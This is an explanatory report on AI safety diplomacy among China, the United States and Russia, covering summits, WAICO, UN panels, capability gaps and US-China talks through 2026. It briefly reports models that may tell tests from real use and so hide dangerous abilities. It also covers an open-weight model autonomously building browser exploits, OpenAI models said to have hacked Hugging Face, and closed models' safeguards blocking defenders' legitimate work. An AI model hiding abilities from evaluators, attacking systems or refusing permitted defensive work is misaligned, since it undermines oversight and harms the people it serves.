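# China, Russia and International Dialogue on AI Safety

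## The risks, the forums and the three governments

International dialogue on AI safety consists of talks, declarations and votes by governments and researchers on how to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. It took its present form in November 2023, when Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, which China attended but Russia did not.

Most of the discussion concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write, program, analyse images and operate a computer, whereas older AI systems did one job each. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of the Bletchley summit, estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Few companies can afford this, and nearly all of them are American or Chinese.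 Training produces a very large file of numbers, the model's parameters or "weights". A company can keep the file on its own servers and sell access, or it can publish the file for anyone to download and run, which makes the model "open-weight". This choice greatly affects what one government can do about another country's AI.

### Misuse, loss of control and military escalation

Misuse is deliberate harmful use of AI, for example to break into computer networks or to make a biological weapon. In autumn 2026, the research group Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu (which also trades as Z.ai), security fixes for the Firefox browser that had not yet reached users. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the model worked backwards from the fixes and built attacks on six recent versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each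 and with no human help. The researchers ran the test in a sealed-off environment and could not repeat the result against Chrome. Still, a criminal in any country can download such a model and use it on victims in another, and its developer cannot recall it. Strict safeguards on models from the United States or China therefore do not protect that country's people from models made in the other.

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. The evidence for this risk is thinner and comes more from laboratory studies, modelling and theory than from recorded harm. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of the time lacked the abilities it would require. They also found that models had become more likely to tell a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. Because software can copy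 itself across the internet in seconds, a system that nobody could stop could spread beyond the country that built it. A government that carefully tests its own companies' systems is therefore still exposed to carelessness abroad.

Military escalation means a crisis or war that grows because of AI in weapons, intelligence or command. Warning software might wrongly classify an exercise as an attack, or two sides' automated systems might react to each other faster than commanders can follow. The most serious version involves nuclear command and control, the systems through which leaders receive warning of attack and order the use of nuclear weapons. Both armed forces can use their systems exactly as they intended and still end up in a war that neither wanted, even with no criminal or runaway machine involved. Since it takes two sides to escalate, neither can remove the danger alone. Bengio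 and colleagues do not devote a chapter to the subject, and arms-control diplomats tend to handle it more than AI institutes do.

### Who talks to whom

Diplomats sort meetings into tracks, and Track 1 means official talks between governments. One example is the September 2026 summit in Washington, where Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents. Outsiders learn about such talks mainly from readouts, the summaries each government publishes, which can contain little detail. China's readout of the summit was one page long, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The White House added that the two leaders had agreed to use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", instead of "artificial intelligence", which he dislikes because "artificial" sounds to him like "fake".

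Track 2 dialogue brings together scholars, scientists or former officials. They can propose ideas that no serving diplomat would risk raising, and their governments can later disown them. In track 1.5 dialogue, some serving officials also take part, usually in a personal capacity. The main reason for holding such meetings is that a proposal can start among scientists and reach a government years later. The meetings are weak evidence of what a government intends, because a professor from Beijing who calls for a treaty may be passing on an official view, testing one, or expressing a personal opinion.

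Some bodies do not fit well into any track, such as the panel of experts advising on the *International AI Safety Report*. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to it. The printed list of nominating countries includes China and Ukraine but not the United States or Russia. The experts gave only technical comments and did not endorse any policy, so having an expert on the panel commits a government to very little.

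### One word for safety and security

Chinese uses one word, *anquan* (安全), for both "safety" and "security". "AI *anquan*" can mean that AI systems do not cause accidents or that they do not endanger the state, and the grammar does not show which is meant.

In December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed a pledge on AI *anquan*, essentially promising to test their models to guarantee it. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace read this as a commitment to guard against catastrophic risks, and as a sign that Chinese and Western developers think alike. Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and official language, read it as a promise about politics. Colville's evidence is a standard that China's internet regulator issued a few months later, with input from ten of the seventeen signatories. It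 requires companies to test a model with at least 2,000 questions covering 31 listed risks. Violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity, are at the top of the list.

Colville is convincing about what the regulator checks but less so about the pledge, because a standard for chatbots on public sale does not establish what the same companies' engineers meant when they promised to look for dangerous behaviour. Both readings may be right. Narrower terms nearby can help in interpreting a particular text. For example, *shikong* (失控), "loss of control", is much harder to read as a reference to censorship.

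### Where the three countries stand at the end of 2026

The best public models are American. In late November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on a widely used index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, scored 47.

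Researchers dispute how much time that represents, but most estimates are close to half a year. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months between 2023 and December 2025, with a range of four to fourteen months. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, to be about level with an American model from the previous December. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found much the same lag for GLM-5.3 on hacking ability alone.

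Trump gave a far larger figure after the September summit, when he put the lead at "at least a year, maybe a year and a half" and added that some people say two. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts the current lag at six or seven months. The closest support for Trump's figure is its estimate that the lag would be 13 or 14 months if Chinese companies could not follow close behind American ones and learn from their models and methods.

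Others see almost no gap. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 3% in October, according to The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*. The figure compares two scores on one test, 81.1 for a DeepSeek model and 83.4 for Anthropic's best, and cannot be converted into months. Only three of the top fifteen models on that test were Chinese. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, went further and titled a report "China has caught up in frontier AI". He was responding to Moonshot's Kimi K3, which in July trailed only the two newest American models on the Artificial Analysis index, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

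British and American government testers examined Kimi K3 the same month and were less impressed. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model reached step 17 on average in a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. The testers examined only hacking, so the result does not refute Fedasiuk on general ability, but it does show that whether a model has "caught up" depends on what one measures.

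The measured gap between Chinese and American models also depends on whether the test questions are public. The Norwegian researcher Havard Tveit Ihle found Chinese models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on tests whose questions stay secret. *China is having another AI moment*, in Hindustan Times, attributes the difference to developers teaching to the test, perhaps unintentionally. Changes in scoring methods also affect the gap. DeepLearning.AI, an education company, reported in *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* that the model scored 60 on the Artificial Analysis index, three points behind the American leader. By late November, the gap between the countries on that index was 18 points, but American companies had released stronger models in between and Artificial Analysis had changed its method. Six to nine months is probably the fairest summary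 of the gap at the end of 2026, and anyone who gives a single exact number should name the test it comes from.

Chips explain much of the gap. According to Bogaart and colleagues, since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the American advantage higher, at roughly sixteen to one. One cause is US export controls, which legally limit sales of advanced chips abroad. Another is that Chinese substitutes are much slower. According to Tom's Hardware, Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT performs 2,000 trillion low-precision calculations a second, compared with 50,000 trillion for Nvidia's Rubin R200. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States and trains a great many engineers, but Zilan Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that neither makes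 up for the missing chips. Qian also reports that of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.

China leads in open-weight models. Most Chinese AI companies release the weights of their best models for free, while the leading American companies sell access to theirs. For now, limiting dangerous open-weight releases to prevent misuse would therefore burden Chinese companies more than American ones.

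Russia is well behind both the United States and China. Herman Gref, the head of Sberbank, the state-controlled bank that develops the GigaChat models, puts Russian models about half a year behind Chinese ones, and Chinese models half a year behind American ones. He blames a shortage of computing power (Kommersant, *Греф назвал причину отставания российских ИИ-моделей от китайских*, 2026). His estimate looks generous to Russia, because the best Russian model ranked only 25th when users compared models in Russian, according to a December 2025 Wall Street Journal report carried by To Vima. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) attributes the widening gap to the war in Ukraine, sanctions and the emigration of specialists. In October 2026 Ukrainian drones hit data centres belonging to Sberbank and its rival Yandex and knocked out 11% of national capacity, according to Notizie.it's *Droni ucraini colpiscono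 data center russi*. Russian businesses are turning to Chinese models, which are cheap and run on the businesses' own machines (The Moscow Times, *Russian Businesses Turn to Chinese AI Models as Demand Surges*, 2026).

This is the main reason there is so much more to report about China than about Russia. An agreement on how companies build and release frontier models needs China but could start without Russia. An agreement on AI in nuclear command would need Russia from the start, because Russia and the United States hold most of the world's nuclear warheads.

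### What counts as evidence of intent

Most government statements about AI risk require no sacrifice. A costly signal is an act that a government or company would avoid if it did not mean what it says, because the act requires one. How much an act should change an observer's mind depends on how many times more likely a sincere government is to do it than an insincere one. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose an observer thinks a government is equally likely to be sincere or insincere. If 95 in 100 sincere governments would sign a vague declaration, and 90 in 100 insincere ones would too, a signature raises the observer's estimate that the government is sincere from 50% to about 51%. If 60 in 100 sincere governments would pass a binding rule that hurts the country's own companies, but only 20 in 100 insincere ones would, passing it raises the estimate from 50% to 75%.

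On this reasoning, speeches are weak evidence, and so is Trump's remark in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". A vote at the United Nations is somewhat stronger, since it goes on record and other states can quote it back. Binding rules, public money and delayed products are stronger still, provided they were motivated by the concern in question. A censorship rule burdens companies heavily, but it is evidence of concern about political speech, and anyone who takes *anquan* to mean accident prevention will misread it. Zhipu temporarily withheld the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the cybersecurity risk, which is a real sacrifice for a company whose rivals give their models away. But during the delay customers could get the model only through Zhipu, which may have offset part of the loss.

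Whether a government sees a risk, whether it wants an agreement about that risk and whether it would keep one are separate questions, and even an act that requires real sacrifice may not be evidence on the one an observer cares about. A government can take loss of control seriously and conclude that the safest course is to build the most powerful systems first. It can also want an agreement without fearing the technology, because limits would hold back whoever is ahead. Trump ascribed this motive to China when he told reporters, "They want to stop our progress". Domestic testing and research budgets are good evidence that a government sees a risk, while what it offers to give up is better evidence that it wants an agreement. Its record under earlier treaties and the chance that others would catch it cheating are better guides to whether it would keep one than its sincerity at signing, since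 leaders and temptations change.

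## What the Chinese government has said and signed

China's official texts are weak evidence of how worried its leaders are about AI. They are better evidence of what Beijing would ask for in a negotiation, because Chinese officials repeat agreed phrases for years and rarely change them by accident. Most of their current phrases about AI date from 2023.

### The first texts, 2017 to 2023

China's State Council, its cabinet, published the *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* in July 2017. It is an industrial plan, best known for the goal of making China the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. The plan calls for AI that is "safe (*anquan*), reliable, and controllable", and the dangers it lists are mostly social, such as job losses and invasions of privacy. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American non-profit that campaigns for an international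 halt to the development of superhuman AI. Its *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) dates China's willingness to engage with other countries from this plan. The plan does mention cooperation on international rules, but a reader in 2017 would not have concluded from it that Beijing feared losing control of AI.

The language was much stronger in July 2023, when the UN Security Council held its first meeting on AI. Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the UN, warned of the technology "turning into a runaway wild horse". He wanted governments to ensure that "risks beyond human control do not occur" and that people can "press the stop button at critical moments". Zhang was describing loss of control more than three months before the Bletchley summit, so Chinese diplomats did not pick up the idea there.

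In October 2023 Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, a short list of principles that Chinese officials have cited ever since. The initiative called for developers to keep AI under human control and supported talks "within the United Nations framework to establish an international institution to govern AI". It also called for every country to have an equal right to develop AI and opposed "exclusive groups" that hold others back. This last objection was plainly aimed at US export controls, which Washington had tightened the day before. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), from a European project that follows Chinese standards-setting, says the principles that shaped China's later diplomacy were respect for national sovereignty and the idea of AI as a global public good.

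Two weeks later, at Bletchley, China joined 27 other countries and the European Union in a declaration that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The signatories named both misuse and unintended problems of control, and agreed that many of the risks "are inherently international in nature". The declaration imposes no obligations, but it remains the most explicit text on catastrophic risk that China and the United States have both signed.

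### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU went slightly further by agreeing to work on thresholds at which a model's risks would count as severe. China sent a delegation but did not sign, although the Chinese company Zhipu joined a separate set of company commitments.

China put more effort that year into the UN General Assembly. In July 2024 the Assembly adopted by consensus a Chinese-sponsored resolution on "capacity-building", the diplomatic term for helping poorer countries acquire skills, computers and institutions. *China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu, 2026) says the resolution ties AI to sustainable development and national sovereignty. China and Zambia chair a Group of Friends for the same cause, whose members are about eighty countries and UN bodies.

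At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang said that "reckless competition among countries" would produce a "gray rhino", meaning a large and obvious danger that everyone ignores. He offered to discuss "robust rules" under the UN. His warning comes closer than most Chinese statements to arguing that the AI race itself is the danger, though a country that is behind in a race has an obvious reason to criticize it.

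In Paris in February 2025, China signed a closing statement on inclusive and sustainable AI while the United States and Britain refused, more or less the reverse of what had happened at Seoul. According to Basu, Vice President JD Vance told the meeting that the American priority was to win the AI race and that safety concerns were a hindrance. China also used the summit to introduce the China AI Safety and Development Association, a coalition of research institutions that presents itself as the counterpart of other countries' AI safety institutes. In New Delhi a year later, China and the United States endorsed a declaration general enough to suit both.

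China did not sign the one summit text that called for governments to work on thresholds, and it signed the two that focused on inclusion and development. The Bletchley declaration, which China also signed, is an exception because it was about danger. But Bletchley was the first summit in the series, and Beijing valued the invitation itself.

### The Action Plan of July 2025

China's most detailed international proposals on safety are in the Global AI Governance Action Plan. Premier Li Qiang presented it in July 2025 at the World AI Conference, which Shanghai hosts every year. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), from a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, picks out the relevant parts of its thirteen points. They include:

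- shared platforms for safety tests, with results that countries would recognise from one another;
- a global framework for sharing information about threats;
- more research on interpretability, which is the study of how a model arrives at its outputs;
- a compliance system and technical safety guidelines for open-source AI.

The item on open-source AI may be the most interesting, because a strict version would apply mainly to Chinese companies. But the plan does not define what compliance would involve. Concordia AI also points out that the plan was issued in the conference's name, not directly in the central government's, and that no ministry had publicly taken charge of carrying it out. Much of the rest of the plan is about access. A translation in Digital Watch's *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* has a long passage on clean power, data centres and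 computing for the "Global South", the developing countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America. Ministers from more than thirty countries and organisations met at the same conference, and China's summary of the meeting emphasised closing the gap between rich and poor countries. Risk was on the agenda but got less attention.

### Xi's speech in Shanghai

Xi attended the conference for the first time on 17 July 2026. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) called on governments to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" and to "ensure that AI is always under human control". He wanted laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to achieve this. None of these ideas was new. Zhang Jun had asked for warning and response mechanisms three years earlier, and Xi also reused the image of AI as a horse, this time a "fine steed" that gallops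 "with both speed and stability". The ideas matter more coming from Xi because officials take their priorities from the top leader's speeches, and a ministry that wants money or authority for AI safety work can now quote him.

Immediately after the sentence on human control, Xi asked countries to "jointly oppose overstretching the national security concept in the field of AI". American officials justify their limits on chip sales by national security, so this amounts to a demand that they end those limits. DW reasonably led its report of the speech with Xi's call for no single country to dominate AI, since three of his four main points concern openness, cultural diversity and global cooperation.

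Xi also offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars over five years. He said China would set up AI application centres with six regional groups, including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, and let thirty countries use its weather-warning system. These offers all concern access to technology, and Xi made no comparable offer for testing frontier models or for research on controlling them.

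The conference's closing text is more specific about danger. Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) gives all fifteen points, four of which deal mainly with security. The statement says leading AI companies should "advance R&D with prudence" and fit large models with guardrails. AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, need clear limits on what they may decide and records of what they did. Governments should set up "crisis management and emergency response mechanisms on a global scale" against terrorists and criminals who misuse AI. Safety researchers in Britain and America also worry about frontier models and agents, so this is a real change from the generalities of 2023. However, a chair's statement is the host's own summary, and the delegations from more than 100 countries and organisations did not sign it.

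### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Li Qiang proposed a world AI organisation in July 2025. A year later, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), headquartered in Shanghai, existed at least formally.

Representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement on the World AI Cooperation Organization on 16 July 2026, according to the *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Asia Times (2026) gives 28, apparently because it leaves out China. Eight more states signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). The total had reached 38 by November, according to *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (2026) from Xinhua, China's state news agency.

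SESEC's list of the first 37 members includes Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa, Kenya, Vietnam and Iran. It does not include India, the United States, Japan or any European Union country. The members' populations add up to about two-fifths of the world's population, less than the "nearly half" in a Chinese estimate that SESEC quotes.

The agreement is modest. In an article-by-article reading, Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, finds four purposes. Members are to develop AI for everyone's benefit, widen cooperation, close the gap in access, and "collectively address AI risks". WAICO's functions are to match countries that need technology with countries that supply it, build skills, align national strategies, rules and technical standards, support joint research and open-source work, and cooperate with the UN and other organisations. None of these functions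 gives it the power to test a model, inspect a company or punish a member, and military AI is outside its remit.

A Council of all members makes decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. Two-thirds of members must be present. The Council tries for consensus, but if that fails, two-thirds of those voting can decide. If all 38 signatories become members, at least 26 would have to attend, and if only 26 did and all of them voted, 18 votes would be enough. China has no veto, so its influence will have to come from hosting the organisation, paying for much of it and supplying technology that other members want. Companies and individuals may also donate if the Council approves. A member can leave with a year's notice.

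The agreement takes effect after only three ratifications. Magliveras worries that WAICO could therefore start with just three members, two of whom would make a quorum. China was the first country to ratify the agreement, in a decision by its legislature on 6 November 2026. The Russian business site Klerk.ru reports that a Russian government decree accepting it took effect on 26 November.

WAICO's stated plans mostly concern access to AI. SESEC lists three priorities: building capacity, matching supply with demand, and helping the UN. Describing the next steps in November, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman spoke of practical cooperation with the Global South and sharing the benefits of AI. WAICO's work on common rules and standards could still be useful for safety, for instance if members agreed on how to test an agent before a hospital or power company uses it. But WAICO cannot do much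 about frontier development, because China is the only member whose companies are near the frontier. A WAICO rule on the most powerful models would in practice bind Chinese companies but not their American rivals, so it is hard to imagine China proposing one.

Joining also has few downsides for a country. Before Kazakhstan signed, its AI ministry told the public that membership would have no negative social, economic or legal consequences (Elgeldina, *Kazakhstan May Become Founding Member of New International AI Organization*). Three weeks before the Shanghai ceremony, the AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, was in Washington, where he signed Kazakhstan up to Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure supplies of chips and minerals (Government of Kazakhstan, *Kazakhstan Joins the Pax Silica Initiative to Develop AI Infrastructure*, 2026). Signing the WAICO agreement is therefore poor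 evidence that a country has taken China's side.

### The UN scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN General Assembly set up two new bodies in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members and reports on the evidence once a year. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting of all 193 member states, together with companies, scientists and campaigners. It first met in Geneva in July 2026 and will meet again in New York in May 2027.

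*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes the panel's first report. The panel found that the ability of AI agents to do software work doubles roughly every four to seven months, while reliable ways of controlling them lag behind. The two chairs, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, made no policy recommendations, because they thought recommendations would politicise the evidence.

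China has supported both bodies throughout. The Action Plan asked for their early launch, and the Chair's Statement endorsed them again in 2026. When the General Assembly voted on the panel's members in February 2026, China was among the 117 countries in favour, and the United States was one of two against. During the Geneva meetings, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, invited organisations worldwide to pool their methods for evaluating AI models. The invitation is a small step, but it concerns testing, unlike most of China's offers to developing countries.

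This support commits Beijing to little because neither body can make binding rules. Magliveras notes that nobody at the UN is discussing a treaty to regulate AI. The General Assembly has so far authorised only one more session of the Dialogue.

In the consultations before Geneva, governments were the only group of participants to rank capacity-building first among their priorities, while most of the others put safety first. A country that wants votes at the UN would therefore talk about capacity-building whatever it thought about safety, which casts doubt on the common suspicion that China does so to distract from safety.

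Observers disagree about whether WAICO helps these bodies or competes with them. Tanner and colleagues call it an attempt to build an alternative structure. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative, according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Basu predicts that China will use WAICO to settle positions among friendly states and then bring them to the UN as a bloc. This seems the most likely of the three and would not require changing the agreement.

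### The Security Council in September 2026

The Security Council returned to AI on 23 September 2026, the day before Xi met Trump at the White House. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports what the heads of the two leading American AI companies proposed. Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested starting with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then build ways to verify each other's commitments, and after that a global alert system. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for fast, shared reporting of incidents and said that OpenAI had slowed its own development before and would do so again.

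Both men sell access to closed models, and the regime they described would be easiest for rich companies to comply with. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, which hosts open models, argued the other side. After OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face that summer, his staff tried to defend it with closed American models, but the models' safeguards blocked them, so they used an open Chinese model instead. Pakistan, a founding member of WAICO, warned that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". China has argued the same since 2023.

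Standing next to Trump the following day, Xi spoke of ensuring that "development of AI is always under human control". He had said almost the same in Shanghai in July, and the phrase goes back to the 2023 Initiative, so he was not borrowing it from the Security Council's speakers. Roytburg suggests he was echoing them, since Bengio and Pakistan's foreign minister had used similar words.

Trump had written that morning that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", adding, "That is China's position also". China's published texts do not support this. In them, China calls for international rules, whereas Trump had told the General Assembly that week that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI. The two positions overlap only on exchanging warnings about serious incidents.

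### Willingness or influence

In nearly everything it has published on AI since 2023, China has called for a central role for the UN, an equal right for every country to develop AI, an end to technology restrictions, and respect for national sovereignty, including each government's right to control what AI systems tell its citizens. Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization* reports that leaders of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a Eurasian group that includes China and Russia, made a similar call for sovereignty and a balance between development and security.

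The rest has changed over three years. The warnings used to come from an ambassador. They now come from the president and explicitly mention frontier models and agents. China earlier supported talks about an international AI institution, and has since founded one in Shanghai.

MIRI reads this record as a sign that the Chinese government wants to coordinate on the dangers of AI. Its strongest evidence is that the warnings began early and have been consistent, since a government that was only posturing would have had little reason to mention a stop button in July 2023. MIRI also cites Xi's agreement with Joe Biden in November 2024 that AI should not control nuclear weapons, which is narrower than the speeches and easier to hold China to.

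But MIRI quotes selectively. It puts Xi's call for "a consensus-based global governance framework" next to the line on loss of control. In the speech, that call comes in a different passage, about aligning development strategies and technical standards so that AI can "better benefit humanity". MIRI also leaves out the sentence about overstretching national security. Several of its items come from scientists such as Yi Zeng, whose fears of human extinction go well beyond anything Xi has said in public.

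Basu thinks China mainly wants influence. In Basu's view, Beijing learned from its long dispute with Washington over internet rules that exporting equipment is not enough, and it now wants the norms to match its own system of state control. Chinese models may stay censored wherever people use them. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) argue in *China’s AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* that China also has a commercial motive, because rules modelled on its own would make it easier for Chinese companies to export their models and more expensive for American companies to compete. Chen Xia, a Chinese columnist quoted in Asia Times, named access to technology and the easing of export controls as the issues China truly cares about.

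The view that China is seeking influence explains more of what it has paid for. The training places, the regional centres and the new organisation all win China friends and customers, but none of them makes a frontier model safer. Influence is a weaker explanation for the warnings about loss of control, which don't help China sell anything, and for the Action Plan's proposals for mutual recognition of safety tests, which would require some openness about Chinese models. A government can also have both motives. Beijing can fear an AI system that nobody can stop and still want Nvidia's chips, so its diplomats have good reason to seek safeguards and chips in the same agreement.

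In its declarations and plans since 2017, China has not offered to limit its own companies, for example by letting foreign experts test those companies' strongest models before release, or by withholding the weights of any model that exceeds an agreed threshold for hacking or biology capabilities. The Trump administration has not made such an offer either.

China's demand for a UN framework is probably its most negotiable position. Beijing has called the UN the "main channel" for AI governance, yet it agreed to the incident channel with Washington alone. Its objection to export controls looks less negotiable, because Chinese officials have put it next to their safety language in almost every major text. An American negotiator who asks for limits on frontier AI should expect Chinese officials to raise chips in the same meeting.

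## US–China government talks on AI, 2024 to 2026

The US and Chinese governments first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024, where Chinese officials raised the issue of chips. They did not hold a second meeting on AI for more than two years. Since talks resumed in 2026, the two governments have set up a dialogue and promised to warn each other about serious AI incidents. The public record consists only of a few short official statements and what participants later told reporters. For 2026, the American account comes mostly from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

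### Geneva, May 2024

The May 2024 meeting on AI grew out of a summit between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping at Woodside, near San Francisco, in November 2023. At the summit, Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious about wanting an emergency line for AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). The two countries' foreign ministers agreed in April 2024 to open talks, and the delegations met on 14 May (dates from World Journal's *落實元首共識 中國外交部：將與美展開AI議題政府對話*).

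Yang Tao, head of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's North American department, led the Chinese delegation. Tarun Chhabra, who handled technology at the White House's National Security Council, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology, led the American one. China's science and industry ministries also sent officials, but the head of its delegation was a diplomat who worked on relations with the United States, while the American leaders were essentially technology specialists.

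Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that a large American delegation arrived with high hopes but was soon disappointed. The Chinese side treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and moved the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser at the time, said Chinese officials see any American proposal to restrict a capability as "a trap".

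The statements the two governments issued afterwards are compatible with this account. The White House said its officials had raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese Foreign Ministry said its officials had protested against American restrictions on Chinese AI and had asked for the UN to be the main forum. Neither government announced an agreement. But the claim that the Chinese side dismissed concerns about loss of control comes only from the four participants, and the newspaper does not say which delegation they belonged to.

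If they are right, this is surprising, because China's UN ambassador had warned the Security Council about risks "beyond human control" only ten months earlier. Sullivan thinks the Chinese were less convinced than the Americans that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, was coming. On that view, a government focused on putting AI into factories would find talk of losing control rather abstract. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in Geneva, doubts this explanation. He says Chinese technologists follow the American laboratories closely, and that China fell behind because it lacked computing power, not because it had chosen a different goal.

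If Sullivan is right, stronger models and real accidents should make Chinese officials more willing to talk about loss of control. In Remler's account, they understood the danger all along but preferred to bargain, and would presumably do so again. It is also possible that the Chinese diplomats simply had instructions about chips and none about loss of control.

### The two-year gap and Claude Mythos

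The Geneva group never met again. Biden and Xi agreed in Peru in November 2024 that AI should not control nuclear weapons, which Sullivan called "a breaking of the seal". He says he urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue but found them not particularly interested. Sullivan is not a neutral source on his successors, but nothing in the record contradicts him. Trump and Xi named AI as a promising field for cooperation when they met in Busan in 2025, according to World Journal, but no talks followed.

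The Trump administration changed its mind in spring 2026, after Anthropic presented Claude Mythos, a model it considered too dangerous for general release. People in industry and government regarded the model as an unprecedented cyberweapon that could break into government databases, banks and health systems. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm over Mythos in Washington and Beijing had prompted quiet discussions about an emergency channel. Remler said that many Chinese technologists admired the model "to the point of despair".

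Mythos probably succeeded where years of speeches had failed because it moved the discussion from runaway AI to hacking. Officials with no particular view on AGI can still worry that a foreign company's model, or a criminal with a copy of it, could shut down a hospital. The change of opinion in Washington was far from complete, though. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, said in May that there was "almost no support" among US policymakers for formal talks, because most of them saw AI as a race that only one country could win.

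### Beijing, May 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. On the Sunday before, a senior American official told reporters that the White House wanted a channel of communication on AI but had not decided what form it would take. Before the summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, said that the two countries should "check brakes before setting off", as quoted in aisafetychina's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

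Four days after Trump left, the Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said the presidents had held constructive exchanges on AI and agreed to a dialogue between their governments. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) includes his full two-sentence statement, which contains no agenda.

Bessent counted talks on "AI protocols" among the three most important achievements of the visit, according to aisafetychina, and said they would aim to stop powerful models from reaching non-state actors, such as criminals and terrorists. Guo did not mention non-state actors. Keeping models from them would require more of China than of the United States, since most leading Chinese companies publish their models' weights.

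Bessent also expected the talks to begin within four to eight weeks. Beijing never confirmed that timetable, and it took about eighteen.

### New York and Washington, September 2026

The first session took place on the evening of Sunday 20 September at the New York headquarters of JPMorgan Chase. Vice Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese team, and Jamieson Greer, the top American trade negotiator, took part alongside Bessent, according to LB.ua, a Ukrainian news site that drew on DW's reporting. Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security.

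AI was one item in a wider trade negotiation. Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026) reported that China's Commerce Ministry called the meeting the "first" AI dialogue, which leaves out the earlier talks in Geneva, and placed it under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* reported that the ministry then listed the AI agreement among the results of four days of economic talks.

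Responsibility for the AI talks passed from diplomats and security officials to tariff negotiators. This helps because Bessent and He already meet regularly and have direct access to their presidents, so AI did not need its own diplomatic process. But neither is a specialist in computer security, and the dialogue now depends on a trade truce that expires on 10 January 2027. Chinese officials, who had to change the subject to raise export controls in Geneva, can now raise them as part of the trade negotiation.

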